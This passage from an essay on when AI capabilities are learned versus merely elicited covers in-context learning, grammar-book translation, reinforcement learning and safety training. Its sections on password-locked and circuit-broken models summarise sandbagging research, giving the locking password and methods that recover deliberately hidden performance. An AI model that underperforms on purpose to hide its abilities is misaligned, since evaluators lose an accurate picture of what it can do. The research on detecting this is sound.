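In *in-context learning*, a model does a task after processing examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes two competing explanations. The first is that the model learned the task during training and the examples only indicate which task to do, so they would resemble A's password. The second is that processing the examples works like a round of training, which adjusts an "inner model" held in the intermediate results, so the examples would resemble B's grammar book.

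### Recognising a task and learning it

Early evidence favoured the first explanation. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples of classification and multiple-choice tasks, but replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy dropped only slightly. It depended more on whether the examples showed the kind of text, the possible labels and the format. The models can't have learned from random labels how to tell a positive review from a negative one, so they must have learned it in training.

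Pan and colleagues then separated *task recognition* from *task learning*, using sixteen classification datasets and three families of models. When the examples had random labels, a model could only recognise the task. To test learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1, and reassigned their meanings for every test prompt, so a model could learn what the symbols meant only from the examples.

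Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about ten points above chance with random labels, and neither larger models nor more examples improved recognition much. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, extra examples helped small models little but large ones a lot. Given sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary, correct labels. Models can therefore both recognize tasks and learn from the examples in a prompt, and how much they learn depends on the model. Pan and colleagues cautioned that learning the symbols might be an advanced kind of recognition, if the model was matching patterns in the examples to concepts from its training.

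Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete during training. This supports treating them as separate abilities, both of which belong to the trained network.

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) changed the example texts instead of the labels. In one condition they applied a fixed code, so that "school", for example, always became "apple". In the other, they replaced each occurrence of a word with a different random word, which left no code to learn. A model that does better in the first condition must have learned something about the code from the prompt. Given fifty example product reviews, Llama 3.1 8B judged 82.6% of reviews correctly with the fixed code and 72.5% with random replacements. Most other differences between the conditions were smaller, and they were no larger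 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

A prompt that seems to teach a model something new can work mainly by cueing knowledge the model already has. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) tested three recent models on 195 languages. For each language, they gave the models sentences with English translations, without naming the language, and asked about its grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. From only sixteen sentence pairs, the models could name 59% to 80% of the languages, depending on the model.

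Adding 128 sentence pairs to the prompt raised the two open models' accuracy by nearly six points compared with giving only the language's name. But with up to 128 pairs, shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences, or removing them altogether, changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The models often quoted sentence pairs as evidence even when the pairs did not match. They were evidently relying mostly on what they had learned about the languages in training.

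Zhang and colleagues then put the sentences into a letter code that made the languages almost impossible to recognise. Shuffling the translations now lowered the two open models' scores by 5.3 and 6.1 points with 128 pairs. Yet much of what the models took from the translations was the grammar of the language they were translated into. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts verbs last, Gemma 4 wrongly attributed this word order to 74% of the languages without it, compared with 15% when there were no translations. For 24 languages that none of the models could identify, neither open model did better than always guessing the most common answer worldwide. However, these questions test whether a model can work out a grammatical rule, and a model might translate a sentence correctly without being able to state the rule.

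### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Garrett Tanzer and colleagues designed the best-known test of whether a model can learn a language through its prompt, Machine Translation from One Book. The language is Kalamang, which has almost no presence on the web, according to *Cartridges* (2025). The model has to translate new sentences with a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences in its prompt.

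*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results for translation from English into Kalamang. On chrF, a simpler version of the chrF++ measure, the original system scored 45.8, and a human linguist working from the same kind of material scored 57.0. Tanzer's team had to select parts of the book because the whole book did not fit in the prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in the whole book and scored 59.1.

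Aycock and colleagues point out several weaknesses in this apparent case of a model learning a language from a textbook and slightly outperforming a person. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each translation direction, and the person may have learned from them while taking it. The book was also written to describe the language to linguists, not to teach it.

Aycock and colleagues found that the book's grammar explanations did not improve translation into English beyond what its translated examples achieved. They also tested translation into Kalamang, and Shaw and colleagues made a similar comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table gives scores for translation into Kalamang on chrF++, which, unlike chrF, takes account of word order. The two teams did not use identical materials and test sets, so their scores are not directly comparable.

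| Material in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 40.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 54.2 |
| Both | 34.4 | 55.1 |

Both models got most of the benefit from the examples alone. GPT-4.1's further gain of 0.9 points from the explanations is well within the margin of error. Gemini's gain of 3.6 points is larger, but Aycock and colleagues attribute it to vocabulary. Across their prompts, scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the full book contains more of those words than the examples alone. Gemini scored higher still, 38.9, with a much shorter prompt of examples chosen because they shared words with the sentence to translate.

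The book was also less useful for harder sentences. Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with Kanuri, an African language with nearly ten million speakers, and wrote more complicated sentences of the kind people might need. GPT-4.1's chrF score rose only from 13.6 without materials to 19.2 with a dictionary and translated examples. A linguist who had the grammar book and a dictionary, but had not studied Kanuri, scored 19.3. A grammar book may not contain enough to make a model or a person a good translator.

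Explanations of grammar can help if the prompt also shows how to apply them. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models dictionary entries and the grammar rules relevant to each sentence. In a second version of the prompt, they arranged the same rules into a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in. For Chintang, this raised one model's chrF score by 11.9 points. Training models to write such analyses themselves helped less, because their analyses often contained mistakes.

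However, the better prompt included part of the translator's work, because it explained how the words of that particular sentence fitted together, which a grammar book doesn't do. It lies somewhere between a grammar book and a pasted answer, and there may be no exact point at which helping a model translate becomes translating for it.

### What the grammar book gives model B

*RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest real counterparts of B. It put ten widely used languages, including French and Turkish, into a letter code and presented each to GPT-5.1 as a new language with an invented name. Without further material, the model produced text unrelated to the original. Word meanings, examples and grammar notes improved its translations into English but hardly improved those from English. Even with all the materials, only 11.9% of the translations into English scored better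 than the worst possible grade on a measure that counts errors.

Zhang and colleagues warn that this kind of code, which reuses a language's own letters and accents, can leave clues about which language it is. Any such clues should have made the task easier, so they can't explain the low scores. B, which translates *well* from a grammar book, is therefore an idealised version of what GPT-5.1 could do, though newer models may come closer.

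B's book and A's password both change the run without changing the weights. But the content of B's translations depends on the content of the book, while the password only determines whether A uses what is already in its weights. If a printer accidentally swapped the words for "dog" and "fish" throughout B's grammar book, B's translations would presumably swap them too. No change to A's password would have that effect, because a wrong password just leaves A translating badly.

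An evaluator can apply the same idea to a real model by altering the information in the prompt and checking whether the output changes to match. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the translations of recognisable languages, the answers hardly changed, so the sentence pairs were triggering an ability the model already had more than teaching it a new one. If the output had followed the altered prompt, that wouldn't have shown that the weights lacked the skill, because a model that had learned a language in training might still follow a false dictionary if it was instructed to.

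## Capabilities that appear only after further training

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Suppose the developers of model B train it on ten thousand translated sentences until it can translate without its grammar book. An outsider who doesn't have model A's password fine-tunes A on a handful of sentences, and A starts translating without the password. Both models now have different weights and do something they didn't do before. Yet it seems natural to say that training gave B the skill but only uncovered one that A already had.

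### The untuned model and the tuned one

Philosophers who identify a model by its parameters and architecture have to count the tuned network as a new model. They see no difference in kind between tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. The tuned model's success is therefore only indirect evidence about the original model. Some of these philosophers think the evidence is good if the tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training. They suggest that the computation needed could measure how hard a capability is to bring out.

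Lewis's reformed analysis helps explain why success after light tuning might be good evidence about a model as it was before. Before its training, B had something like a finkish lack, whereas A already had a basis for translating. A's success is evidence about A before tuning if that basis survived and now produces the translations, but not if the tuning destroyed it and built another. A few examples and small changes to the weights could hardly build a new basis for translating, so the fewer the examples and the smaller the changes, the more likely it is that the old basis produces the translations.

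Someone could object that B's change was just a slow response to a stimulus. A struck glass also changes before it breaks, and *Finkish Dispositions* mentions the build-up of tiny cracks as one way a disposition can produce its effect. The glass was fragile before the cracks appeared. By the same reasoning, B was always disposed to translate *when trained and then asked*, and the changes to its weights were part of its response.

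Lewis's requirement of an x-complete cause seems to exclude this, because B's translations depend on weights that B lacked before the training. But the breaking of the glass also depends on cracks that the glass lacked before the blow, so the analysis must also distinguish changes that supply a missing part of the basis from changes that are steps in the response. There is a reasonable case for counting the new weights as part of the basis, because B will use them for every later request, whereas the cracks belong to a single breaking.

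The analysis applies more easily to a different disposition of the untuned B, which is to *acquire* a basis for translating when trained on the language. Aristotle drew a similar distinction in *On the Soul*. A child who has never studied grammar can know grammar, in the sense that human beings are able to learn it. Someone who has studied it can use that knowledge at will, if nothing outside prevents them, whereas the child must first change by learning.

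Barbara Vetter, in *Potentiality* (2015), calls a potentiality to acquire a further potentiality an *iterated* potentiality. A person who can't play the violin may still be able to learn, but a desk can't. Model B before tuning is like the person who hasn't learned yet, and after tuning it is like the person who has. Model A fits this comparison less neatly, because it has already learned but something in its weights stops it from using what it learned.

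On this account, the power to acquire a skill is a real property of the untuned weights, though it isn't the skill itself. It may also be intrinsic. If its description specifies the training data and procedure, every exact copy of B's weights would respond to that training in the same way, apart from rounding differences. But iterated potentialities are very common. Even a network with random weights could learn to translate if trained on enough text. A useful description of B therefore has to include how much training it would need. Vetter's view allows for this, since potentialities can come in degrees.

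### Adapters, separate and merged

A simpler criterion would be whether the weights changed. If they stayed the same, the skill was already there, and if they changed, training may have added it. B's grammar book already casts doubt on the first part. Adapters show that the answer can also depend on how a developer saves a file.

An *adapter* is a small set of extra numbers that developers train while keeping the original weights fixed. Suppose one of the network's matrices, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 adapter for W consists of two lists, a and b, of 4,096 numbers each. That adds 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% as many as W contains. For an input x, the program computes

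y = Wx + b(a · x)

Here a · x is a single number, found by multiplying the matching entries of a and x and adding the results. It sets how much of b the program adds to the original output.

If the developer stores the adapter in its own file, W keeps every number it had. The developer can also merge the two by adding bᵢaⱼ to the weight in row i and column j, which gives

y = (W + baᵀ)x

Both formulas give the same result for every input. For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), with a = (3, 1), b = (1, 2) and x = (1, 1). The original matrix gives (3, 7), a · x is 4, and the adapter adds (4, 8), for a total of (7, 15). The merged matrix has rows (4, 3) and (9, 6), so every weight differs from W, but it also gives (7, 15).

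Rounding can make a merged model differ slightly from the base model with a separate adapter. If merging should raise a weight from 1 to 1.001, a merged file in BF16 will still contain 1, while a separate adapter would keep the change. The two versions usually compute essentially the same function.

Suppose B's developers had used adapters throughout the network instead of changing its weights directly. While the adapters are separate, B's original weights are intact and the skill depends on something outside them, as it does with the grammar book. Once the adapters are merged into the weights, the skill is in the weights. A thief would therefore need to copy two files before the merge but only one after it. But merging doesn't affect whether B had the skill before training, because the training was the same in both cases.

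Identifying the model with the function it computes would avoid the problem, but it would not distinguish an addition that supplies a skill from one that releases it. The untuned and tuned functions would count as different models, however the developer stores the weights. By the same standard, B would become a different model if someone permanently attached a grammar book to its input, and so would A if someone permanently attached its password, because each would then compute a new function of the user's text.

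The relevant measure is how much of the skill the addition contains, and its size gives only an upper limit on that. At sixteen bits per number, the adapter's 8,192 numbers take up 16,384 bytes, enough for a glossary of about a thousand sixteen-character entries. A large network also has hundreds of matrices that could each have an adapter. Even at 0.05%, an adapter could therefore hold a substantial part of what B needs to learn.

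### Models with a skill that researchers have hidden

To find out what fine-tuning reveals, researchers need models in which they already know whether the skill is present, such as the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues made. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after each problem. Most of the prompts paired with poor answers contained a wrong password, so the models learned to respond to the correct one and not just to any odd text.

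The team then fine-tuned the locked models without the password, on good answers from another source. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't contain the whole skill of programming, so most of it must have been in the weights. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a whole solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

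Training on one subject also uncovered skills in others. The team locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then trained it on 512 demonstrations from only one of them. Performance in both subjects usually recovered about as well as it did when the demonstrations covered both, even if each subject had its own password. Mathematics solutions contain little information about how to write programs, so improvement in the other subject is better evidence of a hidden skill than improvement in the one used for training. On MMLU, the amount of transfer varied between subjects.

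Fine-tuning did not always recover the full skill. Models that could explain mistakes in computer code never reached their password-level performance when the team trained them on reference explanations, but they came very close when it used answers from the strong model they had originally learned to imitate. So the shortfall came from the demonstrations rather than the models. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, also left performance below the password level on many tasks, no matter how many demonstrations the team used.

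Without good demonstrations, the team could sometimes use reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's attempts. This failed when the model's initial attempts were so poor that there were hardly any successes to reinforce. For instance, a locked model that imitated a very weak mathematician rarely produced a correct solution.

Greenblatt and colleagues also worried that they had hidden the skills too shallowly, since they locked most of their models by fine-tuning. In a toy task, they trained small networks to be locked from the start. These networks needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small. The researchers also warned that special training on the hidden skills may have made those skills easier to bring out than skills hidden for other reasons.

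Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made a second kind of locked model for *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by circuit breaking, which disrupts a network's intermediate results when the password is absent. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds without the password. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that four versions of a Mistral model answered correctly. "Instruct" versions were trained to follow instructions. The fine-tuning results are averages over five runs.

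| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Evaluator writes the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

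No method worked best on every model. For the password-locked instruct model, fine-tuning all the weights gave 17.8%, while putting five examples in the prompt gave 51.4%. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would have concluded that the skill was absent. Results also varied widely between runs, with a spread of about 17 points for full fine-tuning of the password-locked base model. Niyigaba and colleagues say this fine-tuning used a small number of demonstrations, so the poor results may be consistent with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that similar questions required a few hundred.

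The last row of the table comes from Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. The team looked for heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperformed, then trained a few extra numbers for those heads alone.

They also switched such heads off without any training. In one test, the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to give wrong answers to MMLU questions. Even with five correct examples in the prompt, it answered only 20.0% correctly. When they also switched off the selected heads, it answered 47.1% correctly. Removing part of a calculation doesn't supply facts about law or biology, so this is strong evidence that the weights already contained what the answers needed.

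### How much training counts as evidence

These experiments suggest judging whether a model already had a capability by comparing what the training supplied with what the skill requires. The name of the training method isn't enough to decide this. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations may pass on behaviour the model would never have produced by itself. The next section considers the same question for reinforcement learning.

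*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training between thousands and tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of it. At sixteen bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences, and the random choice of parameters added no information about the task. A change this small could hardly contain a complex skill, unlike the adapter with room for a glossary.

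The effect of a small amount of training also depends on the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on step-by-step reasoning examples from DeepSeek R1. Just 29 examples substantially improved the reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter version, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse. The examples can't have contained everything the largest model needed, since they didn't have the same effect on the others. Its weights must have contributed the rest, though this could have been an ability to learn quickly from the examples rather than a fully formed reasoning skill.

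Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model absorbs from its training. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss on that example is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A model guessing evenly among four options has a loss of 2 bits. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it, and let L be the final model's average loss on new examples. The *excess description length*, or EDL, over n examples is

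EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits, and both end with an average loss of 0.2 bits, or about an 87% probability on the right answer. One reaches 0.2 after a single example and stays there, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The other's loss falls steadily from 2 to 0.2 over a thousand examples, so its EDL is about 900 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed five hundred times as much information from its training examples.

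Donoway and colleagues explain EDL by imagining that Alice and Bob have identical copies of an untrained model and the same list of questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions, and both train their copies on each answer as it arrives. Answers to which the model already assigns high probability take few bits to send. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and EDL is the part of her message that improved the model's predictions on new questions. Random answers produce an EDL near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

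The measure is an imperfect test of whether a skill was already present. It depends on the training procedure, so a badly chosen one can give a misleading figure. Some of the early bits may only teach the model the expected answer format. Alice's message also leaves out the questions because Bob already has them, but a model could learn something from those too.

In experiments with several families of models, *Bits That Count* found that eliciting an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Sometimes a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit it. In controlled comparisons, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Without these comparisons, "elicited" might just describe whatever a model learns quickly.

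A small amount of training is strong evidence of an existing skill only if the skill requires much more information than the training supplied. One example could teach a model that an invented word means "yes", even if the model had never seen the word before, but it could not teach the vocabulary of a whole language. Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can eliminate many possible rules at once, so a model that already has a short list of candidates may need very little training to find the right one. Like the glass with thin walls, such a model had part of the basis beforehand, but perhaps not all of it.

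Needing a lot of training is much weaker evidence that the skill was absent. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some networks from the start and others by fine-tuning. Both groups had the hidden skill equally, but the networks locked from the start took more data to unlock. Poor demonstrations or an unsuitable training method can also make an existing skill look newly taught. If model A's developers hid its skill thoroughly enough, unlocking it might take as many examples as teaching B a small part of the language.

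An evaluator can learn more by testing the tuned model on material that the training didn't cover. If A's few training sentences never contained the word for "fish" but A now translates it correctly, the training probably didn't supply that word. B could do the same only by working out the meaning from context or from a similar word in another language. After ten thousand sentences, few common words would remain for such a test, so it works best with a small training set and part of the vocabulary set aside from the start.

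## Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities or makes existing ones reliable

When the developers of model B fine-tune it on translated sentences, they give it the right answers. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program instead scores the model's own attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training can add new skills or only make existing ones more reliable. New skills might seem impossible because the model learns only from text it has produced itself.

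### How the training works

In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times. An attempt scores r = 1 if its answer is right and r = 0 if it is wrong. Its *advantage* is then

A = (r − m) / s

where m is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns nothing from problems it never solves.

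### Counting attempts

Researchers measure what a model can reach with repeated attempts by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is about 92%. Researchers usually report the average over many problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly at higher k. Suppose one model has a 1% chance on each of a hundred problems, while another always solves one of them and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 1%, but their pass@256 scores are about 92% and 1%.

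Even a useless model will succeed with enough attempts. Some philosophers of machine learning imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a given five-token answer about three times in 10^24 attempts. Because that chance is not zero, UNIFORM's pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, approaches 100% as k grows.

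Language models give every token some probability, at least before a sampling method cuts off the unlikely ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, includes the argument that reinforcement learning can't expand a model's reasoning because it never introduces token choices outside the base model's distribution. Taken literally, this doesn't establish any limit on reasoning, because no text lies outside that distribution. A more useful test is whether the base model finds a solution within a practical number of attempts.

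### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

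Longer training widened the gap. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems that the team had kept out of its training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions raised its scores at every k.

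Their results include some exceptions. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms, all six versions narrowly beat the base model at k = 256 on MATH500, an easier benchmark. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had not.

Another complication is that a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one about 64% of the time within 1,024 attempts, the most the team used on these problems. The team therefore read some of the solutions. Of six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved and that the team could clearly judge, five had at least one correct chain of reasoning. So did 24 of the 25 hardest problems the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

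### Gains without information about the right answers

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

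One explanation is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours what a model already tends to do, and this model tends to reason in a code-like style, which helps. Another is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly created calculation problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards may therefore have brought out something already in the weights, though perhaps more remembered answers than mathematical skill.

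Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got similar gains without further training. Their method, *power sampling*, aims to choose each complete solution with a probability proportional to the fourth power of its original probability. A solution that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect from power sampling because it sharpens the choice of one token at a time. Suppose one solution has a probability of 0.4, and two others, which share a first word, have 0.3 each. At a temperature of 0.25, the model chooses the shared first word about 84% of the time. Power sampling chooses the most likely solution about 61% of the time.

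On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it left the weights unchanged and used no information about the right answers. The base model was therefore already disposed to do nearly as well as the trained one when sampled this way.

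This does not hold for harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME, whereas reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. By pass@256 that advantage had disappeared, and the base model scored 61.6% to the trained model's 61.4%.

They also had the base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The small share of changed tokens doesn't show that the base model had the whole skill. A typical solution had about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250, enough for a substantial hint. But in the successful solutions the team examined, about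 three quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording.

### Problems the base model did not solve

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present evidence that reinforcement learning can add capabilities. Liu and colleagues had reported in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve, specifically on letter puzzles where the base model did poorly. For a cleaner test, Sun's team wanted problems that could not have been in any model's training data. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players design machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it.

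Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because every attempt failed. Researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and after about 100 steps went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved every test puzzle.

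Failing all 12,800 attempts doesn't prove that the original model could never succeed. A model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts on average would fail them all about 28% of the time. But the training could also have supplied a lot of information. At the team's default settings, each step used 768 attempts. Each pass or fail carries at most one bit, so 450 steps could supply up to 43 kilobytes, which is more than the size of the small adapter that had room for a glossary. The true figure would be much lower, because a failure that was almost certain carries hardly any information.

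Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile the two sides in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small networks from scratch on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, so they knew what the networks had seen. Reinforcement learning didn't raise pass@128 on problems of that length, where it was already near its maximum. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model almost never solved. A solution counted only if both its steps and its answer were right.

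How rare a behavior can be and still be learned through reinforcement learning depends on the amount of training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a game in which a key usually opens a chest, but the player should switch to a hammer after repeated failures. When only one in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original training data showed the switch, reinforcement learning made the models switch even less often. With four to eight times as much reinforcement learning, the models learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs.

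The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch, which is the sum of the groups' pass@k scores for that switch. The odds of learning were even when this number was about 35. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of success and each group had 16 attempts, reaching 35 would take about 22,000 groups.

Supplying a few solutions can also help when a model fails every attempt at a problem. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models on a teacher's solutions to a small number of problems that the models could barely solve or couldn't solve, and then used reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions contributed to that gain, so it isn't evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

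As of late 2026, the evidence supports neither the claim that reinforcement learning cannot add capabilities the base model lacks nor the claim that higher scores always mean new capabilities. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

### What a rare success shows

A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may have been lucky. If so, its answers should not depend on the problem in the right way. Without its grammar book, model B might occasionally write the correct English sentence, but it would be just as likely to write that sentence for a different passage. Model A without its password imitates a weak translator, so its occasional good translations would probably change with the passage. Reinforcement learning could then make good translations more frequent, if they were not too rare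 to begin with.

Rare success can also come from a weak disposition. If a model has a stable 1% chance of solving a problem by sound reasoning when the program, prompt and sampling method are fixed, that chance is a fact about the model, even though which attempts succeed is random.

Or the model may have the parts of a skill but rarely combine them correctly. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 63% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole solution right about 1% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will get the whole solution right about 60% of the time. This could look like a new capability, even though the model could already do each step.

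Combining the parts of a problem may itself be a skill that the model lacks. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems during fine-tuning learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had learned only the separate parts did not improve. The paper notes another team's finding that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also found that trained models reused familiar steps in arrangements they had not seen in training. A model that has learned only the separate parts has only part of the basis for the capability, just as a glass with thin walls but tough material has only part of the basis for fragility.

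### Whether a capability has to be reliable

Under the conditional analysis of model abilities, a model can do a task only if it succeeds *reliably* when its output is directed at that task. Reliability could be part of the capability or only evidence of it.

A model's record of successes is evidence about its probability of success. If a model solves a problem in 1,000 of 100,000 attempts, the record is excellent evidence about its success rate, but the model is still unreliable. UNIFORM could by extraordinary luck give ten right answers in a row and still have no capability. If a capability is a disposition with a probability of success, as Voudouris and colleagues hold, then reliability is a property of the capability and comes in degrees.

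How reliable a capability needs to be depends on its use. A model that is right once in 256 attempts may be useful to someone with a program that checks answers. It is much less useful to someone who wants a translation and can't read the original, because they can't tell which of the 256 versions is right. If the output is dangerous, a single success may be enough to cause harm.

Part of the dispute over reinforcement learning is therefore about which disposition people mean. A base model may be disposed to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts without being disposed to solve it on the first. Training that makes first attempts succeed adds the second disposition, even if it adds no new solutions. But this distinction doesn't account for the Manufactoria result, since the original model failed even with 128 attempts at each puzzle.

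## Whether safety training hides a capability or takes it away

In *safety training*, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests or avoid abusive language, usually after it has acquired most of its knowledge and skills. The model may then refuse to do something it did readily before. People often say that safety training *masks* a capability, which implies that the model still has it.

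### Poisons and antidotes

A poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it. Someone who also takes the antidote will survive, yet the poison seems no less poisonous. Philosophers say that the antidote masks the poison's disposition, meaning that it blocks the response but leaves the causal basis in place. A fink removes the basis. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give the example of a fire that would burn down a house if it got too hot. If a heat detector set off sprinklers that put the fire out, the sprinklers would be a fink. If it instead dropped steel plates around the fireplace, so that the fire kept burning but couldn't spread, the plates would be a mask.

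Lewis wasn't sure that philosophers needed the notion of a mask. One can describe a poison as disposed to kill *if swallowed without its antidote*. The antidote then blocks nothing, because a person who takes it has not met the conditions. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis suggested that the two ways of talking might be only different "styles of book-keeping". He preferred the longer description, since even people who talk of masks would presumably agree that the poison has that disposition too.

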